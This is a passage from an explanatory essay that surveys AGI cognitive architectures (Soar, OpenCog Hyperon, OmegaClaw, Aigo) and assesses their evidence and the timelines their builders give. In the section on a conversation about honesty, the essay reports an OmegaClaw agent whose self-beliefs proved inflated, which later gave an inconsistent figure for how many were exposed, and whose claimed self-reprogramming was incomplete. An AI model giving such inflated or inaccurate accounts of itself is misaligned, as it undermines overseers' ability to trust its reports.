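Agreement between architectures is only modest evidence for their shared design, because their builders read much of the same psychology. Andrea Stocco's group at the University of Washington looked for more direct evidence in brain scans. Hake, Sibert and Stocco's *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data* describes a 2021 study in which Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model against six rival designs. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection, and covered 200 healthy young adults performing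 six tasks. Together, the tasks involved working memory, emotion recognition, decision-making, analogical reasoning, language, mathematics and social inference.

The researchers matched each component to a brain region, such as working memory to the prefrontal cortex. Each design then specified which regions influence which others. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, give the basic equation of the method:

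dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity in the regions, x represents events in the task, and C describes how those events affect the regions. A describes how strongly each region influences the others, and a design that lacks a connection has a zero in that entry of A. Researchers fit each design to the scans and compare how well the designs account for them.

In three of the rival designs, all communication passed through one hub, which was working memory, long-term memory or procedural memory. In the other three, activity flowed in one direction from perception to action, with the memories in different orders. The Common Model fitted the data better than all six. It again fitted the data best when Sibert and colleagues repeated the comparison on scans of 168 people at rest.

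This method is limited to ranking the designs that researchers think to test. Five components allow 20 one-way connections between them, and therefore about a million possible designs, of which the group compared seven. Hake and colleagues addressed this by reanalyzing the 2021 data with a method that infers connections directly from the scans, based on whether past activity in one region improves the prediction of activity in another. The inferred design agreed with the Common Model on 22 of 25 possible connections (counting each region's influence on itself). It also had extra connections from perception and action into long-term memory. Hake and colleagues caution that the inferred connections varied considerably between tasks, and that the result might change if researchers included more brain regions.

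In their article, the model's three founders say that it gives more accurate results than "leading models from neuroscience". That seems too strong. Sibert and colleagues describe the rivals as simplified representatives of possible designs, and one rival is very close to the Common Model, which they say is broadly a hub design centred on working memory, plus a direct connection between perception and action. Stocco was also an author of all three studies, so confirmation by another group would help. Even a perfect match would only concern how the parts of the brain communicate, and a builder of AGI would still need to know what each part should do with the information it receives.

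### Forty years and little breadth

The main objection to Soar is that decades of work have produced capable agents for particular jobs, but nothing close to a general one. One example is TacAir-Soar, a simulated pilot with more than 8,000 rules, developed from 1992 to 1997. Together with RWA-Soar, a related system for helicopters, it flew all of the US military's tactical air missions in simulation, changing plans in flight and communicating in standard military language. In 2022 they were still the largest Soar systems anyone had built. But neither could play tic-tac-toe unless someone added the knowledge for it.

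Laird largely accepts the objection. He rated Soar on abilities he considers important for human-like agents, drawn partly from a list by Newell. He gave it "yes" on eight, "partial" on five and "no" on the remaining two, a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He says an optimist would call this well past halfway, but admits that after 40 years "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing".

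He offers two explanations. One is that the ratings are too generous, because researchers see an ability work in a few tasks and assume it will work in all of them. On a harsher view, many of the "yes" ratings should be "partial". The other is that Soar can't bootstrap itself, meaning it can't start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and become capable across many tasks. The second explanation deserves more attention, because a general agent would need this ability.

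Laird leaves open whether Soar's lack of common sense is a fault in the architecture. Soar may lack the right starting knowledge, its memories and learning methods may be unable to acquire and use that knowledge, or both may be true. When Lenat's learning programs stalled, he similarly couldn't determine the cause from the failure alone.

The group gives no date for AGI in either of its two general accounts. Laird's 2022 assessment ends by noting large gaps, and the article in The Conversation names AGI as the goal.

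### Language models as a source of knowledge

Language models are one way to supply the knowledge that Soar lacks. In 2021, Wray, Kirk and Laird proposed using them as a knowledge source for cognitive agents. *Large Language Models and Cognitive Science* (2024) lists their paper alongside similar work by several other groups. A 2024 paper by the same three, cited in *NL2GenSym* (2025), is about getting language models to produce problem specifications. *NL2GenSym* describes using a language model to turn ordinary language into Soar rules, which programmers have usually written by hand.

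*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a robot with a Soar agent at its core. The paper's first author belongs to the research centre that Laird co-directs. A language model translates what people say into symbols the agent can use, and the agent's symbols back into language. Soar does the reasoning and planning. This could remove Rosie's restriction to limited English, but the project had so far done little to integrate the language model with this particular agent.

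## OpenCog and Hyperon: many learning methods sharing one memory

Ben Goertzel doubts that any single learning rule or decision cycle, such as the one Soar applies to every problem, can do everything a mind does. He and his colleagues therefore built OpenCog and its successor, Hyperon, to run several different methods, including logic, evolutionary search and neural networks. These methods all read from and write to one store of knowledge, so if one gets stuck, another can continue from there.

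### From Webmind to Hyperon

Lenat tried to put the knowledge in by hand, but Goertzel recalls in *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) that the thought of "manually encoding all the knowledge required for human-like cognition" seemed absurd to him. In the early 1990s he wrote programs meant to organize themselves by recognizing patterns. They led to no practical applications, and he couldn't tell whether the idea was wrong or the programs were too small.

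In the late 1990s, Ben Goertzel developed Webmind, which was meant to use the internet to build larger systems by running pattern-recognizing agents on many machines at once, but the technology of the time wasn't good enough. Webmind looped through agents that each performed several functions, while its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, looped through processes, such as logical reasoning and pattern mining, that all worked on a common store called the AtomSpace. This design suited ordinary computers better because they keep memory separate from the processor. It also meant that knowledge was no longer tied to individual agents.

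In 2008 the team released large parts of Novamente as open-source software under the name OpenCog. By Goertzel's account, Novamente had produced research papers and "some limited practical deployments", mainly in language processing and signal analysis.

OpenCog's speed became a serious problem. When Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected OpenCog to Torch, a neural network library, OpenCog was considerably slower than modern neural network software, especially when that software ran on graphics processors. Because all of OpenCog's methods depend on one memory, a slow memory slows them all. Around 2020, several developers began to consider rebuilding the system almost from scratch, which led to Hyperon.

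### The AtomSpace and MeTTa

An ordinary graph is a set of points joined by lines, each connecting two points. In the AtomSpace, these lines, called links, can join any number of points and can also point to other links. The team calls both points and links Atoms, and any Atom can carry a label, such as a type or a probability.

To remember that a school closes its books in June, the accountant's assistant could store the fact as `(closes-books School June)`. It could then store `(corrected-by Accountant (closes-books School June))`, a statement about the first statement. Cyc's logical language can do this too, but Hyperon's programs are also Atoms, so a program can search, add to or rewrite the AtomSpace, including its own code.

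These programs are written in a language called MeTTa, and their basic operation is pattern matching. The pattern `(closes-books $x June)` contains a variable, `$x`, and matching it against the store finds the school. Stored knowledge can also contain variables. In Potapov's example, the store contains `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))`. A query about what follows from Socrates being human matches this rule when `$x` is Socrates, so the answer is that Socrates is mortal.

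He also describes a small program about frogs. One rule defines a frog as anything that croaks and eats flies, and another makes anything green if it is a frog. The store records that Fritz croaks and eats flies. Asked whether Fritz is green, MeTTa applies the two rules and returns "true". Asked which things are green, it uses the same rules in the other direction and returns Fritz. But the store contains nothing about what Sam does, so when asked whether Sam is green, MeTTa returns the unfinished condition that he croaks and eats flies. Returning "false" would be a mistake, since the system doesn't know whether Sam is green. The unfinished condition is useful because it shows what another component would have to find out.

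The AtomSpace can also hold wrapped code from outside MeTTa, from simple arithmetic to a whole neural network. MeTTa can run this code but can't examine how it works, so for a neural network, sharing the memory may only mean that other components can send it inputs and read its outputs. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes* describe a second method, QuantiMORK, which represents a network's numbers inside the AtomSpace.

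Goertzel was wary of inventing a language because he had seen AGI researchers decide they needed a better programming language first, then spend most of their careers on it. He defends MeTTa on the grounds that his team had already built prototypes and knew what it needed. During the pandemic he also convinced himself that nearly all the methods in his design could be approximated by two operations on the AtomSpace, folding and unfolding. Folding reduces a structure to a result, such as the sum of a list, while unfolding builds a structure from a starting point, such as a chain of inferences. Making these two operations fast should speed up every method that uses them.

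But such a flexible language is easy to break. Adam Vandervorst, another developer, describes a programmer who used a comma to mean a pair of items. A later version of the matching function gave the comma a special meaning, and the programmer's code stopped working. As more people write components for the same memory, they will need a way to prevent such conflicts.

### Logic, evolution and attention

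Three of the methods that use the AtomSpace have been part of Goertzel's plans for many years.

**Probabilistic Logic Networks** (PLN) reason with uncertain statements. Hyperon's project forum says that PLN covers deduction, induction (from cases to a general rule) and abduction (from an observation to a likely explanation). Even a two-step deduction takes some care. Suppose 90 percent of schools close their books in June, and 80 percent of clients that do so need an autumn audit. Multiplying these gives 72 percent, but that leaves out schools with a different closing date. If 30 percent of clients with other dates also need an autumn audit, ordinary probability gives

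P(audit) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75

This assumes that schools need autumn audits as often as other clients with the same closing date. Lenat's team stopped using numerical certainties because dozens of people were inventing the numbers. A system like Hyperon will have the same problem unless it gets its numbers from data or from its other methods.

**Evolutionary program learning** looks for a small program that fits a set of examples. Hyperon does this with a method called MOSES, which tries many candidates, keeps those that score best, makes altered versions of them and repeats the process. It can discover a rule nobody wrote down, but the number of possible programs grows very quickly with the number of facts they can use.

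**Economic Attention Networks** (ECAN) direct the system's effort by treating importance as a limited currency. Atoms gain importance by being useful, give it up to remain in focus, and pass some of it along their links to related Atoms. Other methods can then work mainly on the Atoms with the most importance.

### One method gets stuck

Goertzel calls the way these methods should interact cognitive synergy. *OpenCog Hyperon* traces the idea to how the brain, when it gets stuck on a problem, translates it from one kind of memory to another so that it can use a different kind of learning. When Soar gets stuck, it instead opens a substate and runs the same cycle there.

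Suppose the accountant asks which clients will send their papers late this year. PLN finds no rules about lateness, so it can't build a chain of reasoning. But evolutionary search can work with the AtomSpace's records of 60 past filings, which include 20 yes-or-no facts about each client.

The search is large, though. If a rule combines three of the 20 facts, and each can be either true or false, there are 1,140 × 8 = 9,120 possible rules. With only 60 filings to test them on, some rules will fit by luck. Suppose ECAN has given high importance to six of the facts because they were useful in earlier work on deadlines. Limiting the search to those six leaves 20 × 8 = 160 rules. The search finds that clients who use an outside bookkeeper, have no finance manager and close their books in June were late in eight cases out of ten.

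The search writes the rule into the AtomSpace, where PLN can use it. The AtomSpace also contains last week's correction, that the school closes its books in June, and the fact that the school has an outside bookkeeper and no finance manager. From these, PLN infers that the school will probably be late. PLN had no rule to apply until the search found one, and the search would have used December as the month the school closes its books if it had only the old records.

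The same arrangement can also make results worse. If ECAN had given low importance to the finance manager, the search would have missed the best rule, which it might have found without ECAN. It can also be unclear what a number in the shared memory represents. Eight cases out of ten is weaker evidence than 800 out of 1,000, and PLN needs to distinguish between them even though both give 80 percent. *ActPC-Chem* (2024), a paper on one of Hyperon's newer learning methods, calls shared probabilistic meaning "a good start" but says that "it doesn't go far enough". It hypothesizes that a particular kind of logic could serve as the components' common language. More than 15 years after OpenCog's release, the team was still working out how the methods should interpret one another's results.

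### PRIMUS

Hyperon is the software, and PRIMUS is the cognitive architecture that the team is building with it. In December 2025, MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* reported that Goertzel had released a detailed white paper on how the two fit together. According to Knowt, PRIMUS runs two main loops in the AtomSpace. One pursues goals, and the other works in the background, looking for patterns and tidying up what the system knows. In the accountant's case, the background loop might find the rule about late papers before she asks.

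Besides logic, evolution and attention, the design includes a memory that retrieves related items, a system for balancing several motives, methods for learning subgoals, and ways to transfer learning from one subject to another.

Goertzel thinks continual learning requires a new learning algorithm, and predictive coding is meant to be that algorithm. In standard training, software calculates the error at the network's output and sends it back through all the layers. In predictive coding, each layer predicts activity in a neighbouring layer and learns from its own error. Goertzel's *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* describes FabricPC, his team's predictive coding software, as stronger than the standard method for continual learning. This is his own assessment, and the agent his team was running in 2026 did not yet use predictive coding.

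### OmegaClaw

That agent is OmegaClaw. Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET (which Goertzel founded), wrote the first version after Goertzel challenged him to remake OpenClaw, a language-model agent, in MeTTa. According to Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Hammer needed a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa and a dozen or so lines of another language.

OmegaClaw is a harness that uses the AtomSpace as part of its memory. *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a developer guide from the software company Fetch.ai, explains how it runs. When a message arrives, the software gives a language model the recent history, the results of its last actions and a list of available skills. These include searching memory, searching the web, running commands and calling one of two logic engines, PLN or the related NAL. The model picks a skill, the software runs it, and the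 result goes into the next prompt. By default, the loop can continue for 50 turns after a message from a person. It then goes idle but runs another turn every ten minutes, so the agent can return to unfinished work without being asked.

The guide says that the language model "orchestrates" the logic engines. This is awkward for Goertzel because he wants the language model to be only one component, but in OmegaClaw it largely runs the loop. The model controls what OmegaClaw stores and when it searches its memory, so OmegaClaw could lose the accountant's correction just as an ordinary harness could. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel describes running a small group of these agents from a laptop that held only their control loops, while most of their processing ran on cloud computers.

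He says his team is gradually moving control from the language model to the AtomSpace. Two parts of the design are meant to help.

**Context Frames** hold the state of a task. For the accountant, a frame might contain the goal of producing a schedule, the June date and who supplied it, the plan, the remaining steps, and a test for when the schedule is complete. The frame is outside the language model's context window, so it persists when a session ends or someone replaces the model.

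**Module Spaces** put a standard interface around each component, whether it is a neural network, a theorem prover or a program on another machine. Engineers can run a new component in "shadow mode" next to the old one. Both receive the same inputs, but the agent acts only on the old component's outputs until the new one has proved better.

Video Highlight's *Hyperclaw*, a summary of a February 2026 video by Goertzel, describes a two-stage plan. In the first stage, the software coordinates several language models on research work such as quantitative finance. PLN and evolutionary search begin to work together through the AtomSpace only in the second stage, so the distinctive part of Goertzel's approach was still mostly to come.

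### A conversation about honesty

Goertzel's most detailed demonstration is a conversation with the first OmegaClaw agent, which his team named Max Botnick. With the help of several language models, he had written a mathematical paper arguing that honesty usually benefits an agent that can examine and change itself. He gave the agent the paper and asked for its response.

The agent replied that the proof assumed too much. It argued that an agent can only correct errors it can detect, and that two beliefs stored in separate contexts may contradict each other without either looking wrong by itself. As evidence, it cited an earlier exercise in which it had recorded seven beliefs about itself. When a colleague of Goertzel's challenged them, five turned out to be inflated.

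Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about audits that compare beliefs across contexts on a fixed schedule. The theorem limits total dishonesty to a fraction whose denominator is λθ − B, where λ is the penalty for dishonesty, θ is the share of hidden errors that the audits expose, and B is a constant for the cost of repairs. The limit holds only if λθ is greater than B. If the audits expose nothing, θ is zero, and raising the penalty makes no difference.

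This was a good objection, and it improved the paper, but it is much weaker evidence about Hyperon. The agent later used its own history to estimate θ as 2/7, because the colleague had caught two of the seven beliefs. Earlier it had said that his challenge exposed five. The calculation is wrong either way, because the total shouldn't include the two accurate beliefs. If five beliefs were inflated, the share exposed was either two fifths or all of them. Goertzel presents the figure as a sign that the agent had connected the theory to its own experience, and doesn't mention the discrepancy.

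He also says in his subtitle that the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly". When he checked a few days later, the agent reported that it had built the auditing components but wasn't yet running them in its main loop.

It is also unclear how much the AtomSpace contributed. A strong language model might have made the same objection if given the paper and a plain-text note about the seven beliefs. An ablation that replaced the AtomSpace with such notes would help settle this. Goertzel says that the agent makes "rather light use" of Hyperon's symbolic reasoning and is definitely not human-level AGI.

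Other evidence for Hyperon also comes from its makers. The ASI Alliance, a group of organizations that Goertzel leads, describes the current AtomSpace and MeTTa as "extremely fast and scalable". If this is true, the team has fixed OpenCog's worst practical problem. But even with a fast shared memory, the learning methods might not help one another much.

### Adding one mechanism at a time

The AGI-26 conference took place in San Francisco in late July 2026 (The AI Collective (2026), a partner of the event, gave the dates as 27 to 30 July). Goertzel met many people there who had given their AI agents a pile of research papers, including his, and told them to turn the whole pile into an AGI. He thought they were on to something, but that they were trying to do too much at once. With colleagues, he worked out a slower procedure, which he describes in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (RSI stands for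 recursive self-improvement):

1. **Baseline.** Take a "hive", a group of OmegaClaw agents that work together, and measure how well it does on a wide range of tests.
2. **Add one mechanism.** Choose an idea from the research literature, such as a new way to control attention, then implement it and connect it to the hive.
3. **Evaluate.** Compare the new version with its parent under the same conditions.
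4. **Tune.** Adjust the mechanism and its connections until it is good enough or stops improving.
5. **Promote, park or reject.** Make the mechanism part of the hive, set it aside, or drop it. Then start again with another.

The agents do most of the programming and testing, while people choose the direction and help when the agents get stuck. Each successful addition should make the hive better at building the next one. Goertzel calls this "a positive-feedback hypothesis" and says it "remains to be demonstrated". He says it could fail if, for example, the agents keep writing fragile code or the mechanisms in PRIMUS don't help one another.

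The first step was not yet possible when he wrote, because the loop required a set of tests that he and his colleagues didn't have. He noticed this while they were planning the loop, and has since proposed a set. He argues that a mechanism should count as progress only if it improves the hive's weakest abilities as well as its strongest, the gain holds up on new problems, and an ablation shows that the mechanism caused it. The conversation about honesty doesn't meet that standard.

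### Too many components to tune

Goertzel uses the loop to answer an objection he raises against the people with the piles of papers. A component that works in a small test almost always needs a lot of adjustment to work at full size, which may include changing how it represents knowledge or communicates with neighbouring components. Doing this for dozens of components at once is, he says, "an intractable global optimization problem".

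The arithmetic supports him. A system with 20 components and three possible settings for each has 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Adding the components one at a time and trying three settings for each takes only 60 tests.

Those 60 tests will find the best combination only if the right setting for each component doesn't depend on the others. Cognitive synergy implies that it often does depend on them. If the team tunes attention allocation while logic is the only method using it, the same settings may leave evolutionary search without the facts it needs when it is added later. The team could instead test every pair of components with every pair of settings. That would take 190 × 9 = 1,710 tests, which is still manageable, but it would miss any effect that requires three components.

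Goertzel expects some groups to readjust earlier mechanisms as the neighbouring ones mature. He also wants many hives to work in parallel, adding mechanisms in different orders and copying the best results from one another. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders for 20 components, so even a hundred hives would try only a tiny fraction of them. But many orders may produce similar results, and engineers routinely build good aircraft and operating systems without finding the best possible design. His reply makes the tuning problem look manageable if the interactions between components are mostly weak, but tuning one component at a time becomes less reliable as the synergy he hopes for grows stronger.

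### If intelligence appears only at the end

Goertzel also considers the possibility that general intelligence emerges from the whole system. Performance might jump with 20 mechanisms in place but not with any 19 of them. Tests along the way would then be misleading, because a necessary part might look useless until the last one was added.

He replies that a good component will usually show some benefit early, even if its full value comes later. For example, he says that adding slow, deliberate reasoning should make a system much better at hard problems and perhaps slightly worse at tasks that need a quick reaction. Tests would reveal both effects, and the developers could then add a control for when the system uses slow reasoning. He expects that a group of components will occasionally "click together" and produce a larger improvement.

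This is plausible for deliberate reasoning, which is useful by itself, but other components may be useful only together. For example, one component might detect contradictions between beliefs and another might resolve them. The detector alone would take up time without fixing anything, and the resolver alone would have nothing to work on. Whichever one the team added first, the test would show no benefit, and the team might reject it. Goertzel's plan to test small groups of mechanisms separately and in every combination would catch this pair. It couldn't test every combination in a larger set, because 20 mechanisms have more than a million combinations.

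In his OpenBGI post, Goertzel describes his approach as one "whose big intelligence payoff comes only when all the parts are effectively working together". This is consistent with his reply if each part brings a small gain and the whole brings a large one. But then the small gains are poor evidence that the large one will follow. A team could add ten mechanisms, measure ten modest improvements, and still not know whether it was halfway to AGI or had only built a somewhat better assistant.

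As with Cyc, supporters could answer any disappointing result by asking for more, in this case the remaining mechanisms. His loop does at least record every failure. For that record to test the design, the team would have to state in advance how much improvement it expects from, say, the first ten mechanisms, and what result would make it give up on the design.

### Goertzel's dates

Goertzel has given several dates for human-level AGI, and the wording matters.

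| When he gave it | Estimate | Condition or context |
|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | Ten years | "If We Really, Really Try" |
| January 2026 | Probably 2027 or 2028; possible but not probable in 2026 | A breakthrough, which he doubts will come from scaling language models |
| Spring 2026 | As soon as 12 to 18 months, but "could easily be 36-48" | An appeal for staff, partners and investors |
| Later in 2026 | 2029, perhaps as early as 2027 or as late as 2032 | Agreement with Ray Kurzweil's projection from computing power |

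The 2007 date comes from the title of a talk, "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try", as Goertzel recalled it to Shapira in 2026. He says the prediction didn't fail, because the world didn't try until ChatGPT convinced people with money that AGI was worth pursuing. That is a fair reading of the title, but it makes the prediction almost impossible to refute. If the ten years began with ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they would end in 2032, at the late end of his current range. But most of the money since then has gone into language models, and very little into his own design.

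Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known in 2005 how hard people would try. Goertzel answered that Kurzweil's curves already accounted for how quickly society invests in new technology. It is difficult to be very confident both in those curves and in the claim that effort could have brought AGI forward from 2029 to 2017. If effort matters that much, a curve that assumes a normal level of effort could be wrong by many years in either direction.

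Goertzel's *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (January 2026) names Hyperon as only one of several approaches that might produce the breakthrough, so his best guess of 2027 or 2028 covers any of them. The spring estimate is closer to a delivery date for his own system, since he made it while recruiting for OpenBGI, a new organization that he hopes will deploy the first human-level AGI. It was 2027 in the fast case and 2029 or 2030 in the slow one. His later central estimate of 2029 is a year or two after the January guess, although the ranges overlap.

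The remaining work gives a rough check on these dates. The team's roadmap for OmegaClaw allots "the next year-plus" to several major additions, including better control of inference, the creation of new concepts, and predictive coding. In the fast case, that roadmap alone would take up most of the 12 to 18 months. The new loop would then need time for each mechanism. If 20 mechanisms took two months each, a single hive that started in August 2026 would finish at the end of 2029. Parallel hives could shorten this, but failed mechanisms and repeated tuning would lengthen it.

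Goertzel's programme also depends partly on crypto tokens, and he expects them to play a role in OpenBGI's network where needed. The value of such tokens can rise when people expect a breakthrough soon, so he has a financial reason to give early dates and describe demonstrations generously. Other AI companies have similar incentives when they raise money. This doesn't make his estimates wrong, but it is a good reason to give more weight to results that outsiders can check. The tokens have also influenced the engineering. The team designed MeTTa partly as a language for blockchain contracts, and under the February plan, the agent software would run on the alliance's own blockchain, ASI:Chain.

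After AGI-26, Goertzel wrote that there was "no guarantee" that the loop would reach human-level AGI. He also predicted "a striking explosion in traction and capability" over the following three, six and twelve months. The twelve-month period ends in August 2027.

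## Aigo: a roadmap stated in staff and months

Goertzel admits that his plan might not reach human-level AGI. Peter Voss, who coined the term "AGI" with Goertzel and Shane Legg in 2002, expresses much less doubt about his own. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss writes that his company, Aigo, is "definitely not at a research stage but rather in full development mode". He sees no fundamental theoretical or technical obstacle and expects extra staff to solve the remaining engineering problems. The post is undated, but Voss mentions a shift to pure AGI work in late 2024 and a project that began just over a year earlier, so he probably wrote it around the end of 2025.

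Voss trained as an engineer, built a business software company in South Africa and listed it on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. He sold his interest in 1993, spent years studying intelligence, and started his first AI company in 2001. He aims to build a system that runs on a single off-the-shelf computer and can learn any cognitive task that a smart, educated remote worker can. It must learn by itself, with no more training material, help or time than the worker would need.

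### Storing a concept

Voss calls his design an integrated neuro-symbolic architecture, or INSA. Perception, memory, language and reasoning all use the same store of knowledge. This resembles Hyperon's shared memory, but Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Concepts is All You Need*, object to building a mind from separate modules. They argue that memory, learning and reasoning interact so constantly that engineers have to build them together, around one graph. This puts Aigo at the edge of the engineering-first approach, since its parts have distinct functions but few clear boundaries. The integration may also make ablations harder, because it is difficult to remove one part without changing the others.

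In the graph, a concept is a vector, a list of numbers that each measure one feature. The paper uses the example of Rover, dog and animal. Suppose the system encounters Rover and stores his height, his number of legs and the pitch of his bark. After it encounters more dogs, it forms the concept "dog" from the features they share, and connects Rover to "dog" and "dog" to "animal". If someone then tells it that dogs need a licence, it can work out that Rover needs one. Actions are also vectors. A ball's bouncing, for instance, has a frequency, a height and a speed.

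Language models also use vectors, but Voss and Jovanović point to three differences. Aigo's vectors are supposed to describe features of real things, whereas a language model's come from patterns in its training text. Aigo's vectors can vary in length, unlike a language model's, so each concept can have as many features as it needs. They can also change while the system is in use. The graph also serves as short-term memory, because the system can mark the parts that matter to the current conversation as active.

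All of this requires fast access to the graph. In the company's own comparison, Aigo's graph completed a million searches in 446 milliseconds, while Neo4j, a widely used graph database, took about twelve and a half minutes. Much of the gap may arise because a separate database has to receive and interpret each request. The result is a good reason to keep the graph inside the program, but it isn't evidence that the concepts in the graph are good.

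### What a replication would need

The paper doesn't give enough detail for a team to rebuild Aigo. It contains no learning algorithm or code, and it doesn't explain how the system decides which features to record, how it compares two vectors of different lengths, or how similar several animals must be before it creates a concept for them. If Rover loses a leg, the system could widen its concept of a dog, record an exception or start a new concept, but the paper gives no rule for choosing.

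The paper lists concept formation among the features the team still had to add. The 2023 Aigo system also lacked integrated low-level vectors and could no longer take in images or sound, although earlier prototypes had worked with several senses. So Voss and Jovanović were describing a design that their system only partly followed.

Voss, in *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI*, says that INSA has solved the problems that held back earlier cognitive architectures, including how to move smoothly between patterns and symbols. He doesn't explain how. *INSA versus English* (2025), a post on a rival project's blog, asks what kind of neural network INSA uses, since ordinary ones seem incompatible with learning in real time. The question is fair, even if a rival has reason to be critical. Voss says that Aigo doesn't use backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network. Other methods exist,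 such as the predictive coding that Goertzel's team is working on, but Voss lists only general mechanisms: pattern learning, matching, prediction, completion, association, generalization, memory, imitation and some reinforcement learning.

### Learning one sentence at a time

Voss objects to backpropagation because, he says, it requires all the core training data at the start and produces a frozen model. That is too strong, because engineers can continue training a network on new data, at the risk of catastrophic forgetting. But today's language models are indeed frozen while people are using them.

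Aigo is meant to check, as each sentence arrives, whether it understands the sentence and whether the sentence contradicts its existing knowledge. If either check finds a problem, it can ask a question or look for more information before changing the graph.

In the accountant's case, the system would already have December as the school's closing date. Her correction conflicts with that date, so the system might ask whether the change applies only to this client, then replace December with June. This would be continual learning, because the system would update what it knows instead of storing the correction as a separate note to retrieve later.

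But noticing a contradiction is easier than resolving it. The accountant is probably right about her own client, but a caller who insists that the tax deadline has moved may be wrong. The system needs a way to decide which speaker is right, and if it chooses wrongly, it will use the mistake to judge later sentences. Voss says this checking eliminates hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. It might reduce them, but the system could still produce false statements by reasoning carefully from a false premise.

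### The turn to call centres

Voss understood early that selling a product could damage the research. In Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*, an undated interview from the period when his company was automating phone calls, he said it is "always quicker and cheaper to get good results" by coding human knowledge into a system by hand. He was using the phone business to fund a separate research company, AGI Innovations, so that customers' needs wouldn't determine what the researchers built.

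Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, call this problem the "Narrow AI Trap". People want to show progress quickly, so programmers use their own intelligence to get a particular result, without making the system any better at learning. For example, if a florist wants callers to be able to change a delivery date, a programmer can write a rule for that request in an afternoon. Teaching a system what deliveries, dates and promises are would take far longer, and the system would handle the call worse at first.

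Voss then walked into the trap himself, "with eyes wide open". He says an AGI prototype had produced several impressive demonstrations by about 2019, but the company soon turned to call-centre products. To make them reliable quickly, his team added many hand-written rules about language, logic and business. 1-800-Flowers was one of the customers, according to Intel's podcast InTechnology. Voss says the commercial technology has brought in more than $100 million in revenue.

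This revenue shows that the product was useful, but not how much of its usefulness came from general learning and how much from the rules. When Voss returned to AGI in late 2024, the team removed all the hand-written rules and specialised code, and put vision and other senses back in. Giving up that work suggests that he takes his own warning seriously. It also means that the company's commercial record comes largely from an earlier version of the system.

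The same problem affects the best published test of Aigo, which the company ran in August 2023. The testers gave 419 simple statements to Aigo, GPT-4 and Claude 2, then asked 737 questions about them. Some statements corrected earlier ones. For example, the testers stated that Tina wants a dog and a cat, then that she only wants a cat. Aigo started with a few thousand general concepts, such as "person" and "red".

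| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Aigo | 88.89% |
| Claude 2 | 35.33% |
| GPT-4 | Under 1% |

This is a sensible thing to test because it is close to what the accountant needs. But the company chose the questions and marked the answers, and neither exact percentage matches a whole number of correct answers out of 737, so there may have been partial credit or a different total. Voss and Jovanović say that GPT-4 "was unable to perform the test". Its context window held 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have been too few for all the statements, questions and answers. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it could reason. Claude 2 had room for 100,000 tokens and is the fairer comparison, though both models are now very old. Most importantly, the 2023 version of Aigo still had its rule systems, so its score can't be credited to the engine Voss is building now.

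### Teaching it like a child

The new engine learns from a curriculum that roughly follows child development from the age of three. The first lessons use examples and exercises tied to things the engine can perceive, so that it connects a word like "under" to an arrangement of objects. Later lessons are more abstract and leave more of the learning to the engine, until it can study with little help. About half of the team are what Voss calls AI psychologists. They write the lessons, design tests of what the engine has understood, and work with the engineers to fix problems.

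To justify teaching this way, Voss argues that a child learns language and reasoning from a few million words, with a brain that uses about 20 watts, while a large language model needs ten trillion words or more. The comparison shows that learning from much less text is possible, but not that Aigo's methods can do it, since a child also has years of sight, touch and contact with other people, and a brain that evolved for this kind of learning. Voss replies that the brain's abilities evolved through fairly simple mechanisms, and that his system copies them. He also thinks an AGI could work with weak senses and little dexterity, perhaps with only a computer screen, a keyboard and a mouse.

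He says that the system has reached roughly the language and reasoning ability of three- and four-year-olds, and that the team is extending it to that of a five-year-old. Getting this far took less than ten person-years and no spending on cloud training. He names no outside tester. The company uses its own benchmarks and what he calls industry-standard cognitive tests, but he doesn't name the tests or give any scores.

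An age is also an imprecise description of ability, because a system might follow instructions as well as a four-year-old but fail to understand why someone is upset.

### Twelve people, fifty more, 18 to 24 months

Voss has a team of 12, most of whom have worked on the project for eight years or more. He has identified tasks for about 50 more people and says that with them the team would reach adult-level AGI in 18 to 24 months.

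If all 62 people worked from the first day, the work would take 93 to 124 person-years, a small fraction of what Cyc took. The period begins only once the staff are in place, so if they had joined at the start of 2026, it would have ended between the middle and the end of 2027. The current team alone would need about eight to ten years to do the same work, assuming it divides evenly.

It probably doesn't. Some tasks can run in parallel, such as improving the system's vision and connecting it to other software. The curriculum is harder to divide because each stage depends on the one before. To get from age four to 18 in 18 to 24 months, the system would have to gain a year of development every six or seven weeks. The current project had been running for more than a year when Voss reported that it was still working on age five, although some of that time went into rebuilding the engine.

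Voss answers that learning should speed up as the system needs less help. Lenat had a similar hope that Cyc would one day learn by reading. Nearly all of Voss's schedule depends on this speedup. The team could test for it by recording how many staff hours each new skill takes, but Voss gives no such figures. The schedule would be easier to believe if a five-year-old's skills took far fewer hours each to teach than a three-year-old's did.

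His confidence that no research problems remain also comes from work on a system at the level of a small child. The system has yet to reach adult-level reasoning, planning and understanding of other minds, and a missing idea might not become obvious until it does.

Voss has given short time frames before. In the interview with Emerj, he said commercially useful, near-human AGI might take 18 months or three years. No such system appeared in either period, but it would be unfair to call this a failed prediction, because Emerj reported that nothing was conclusive. By April 2014, the podcast host Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]* listed Voss's "[revised] optimism" and his timeline for AGI among an interview's topics, which suggests that Voss had already changed his mind about the timeline at least once.

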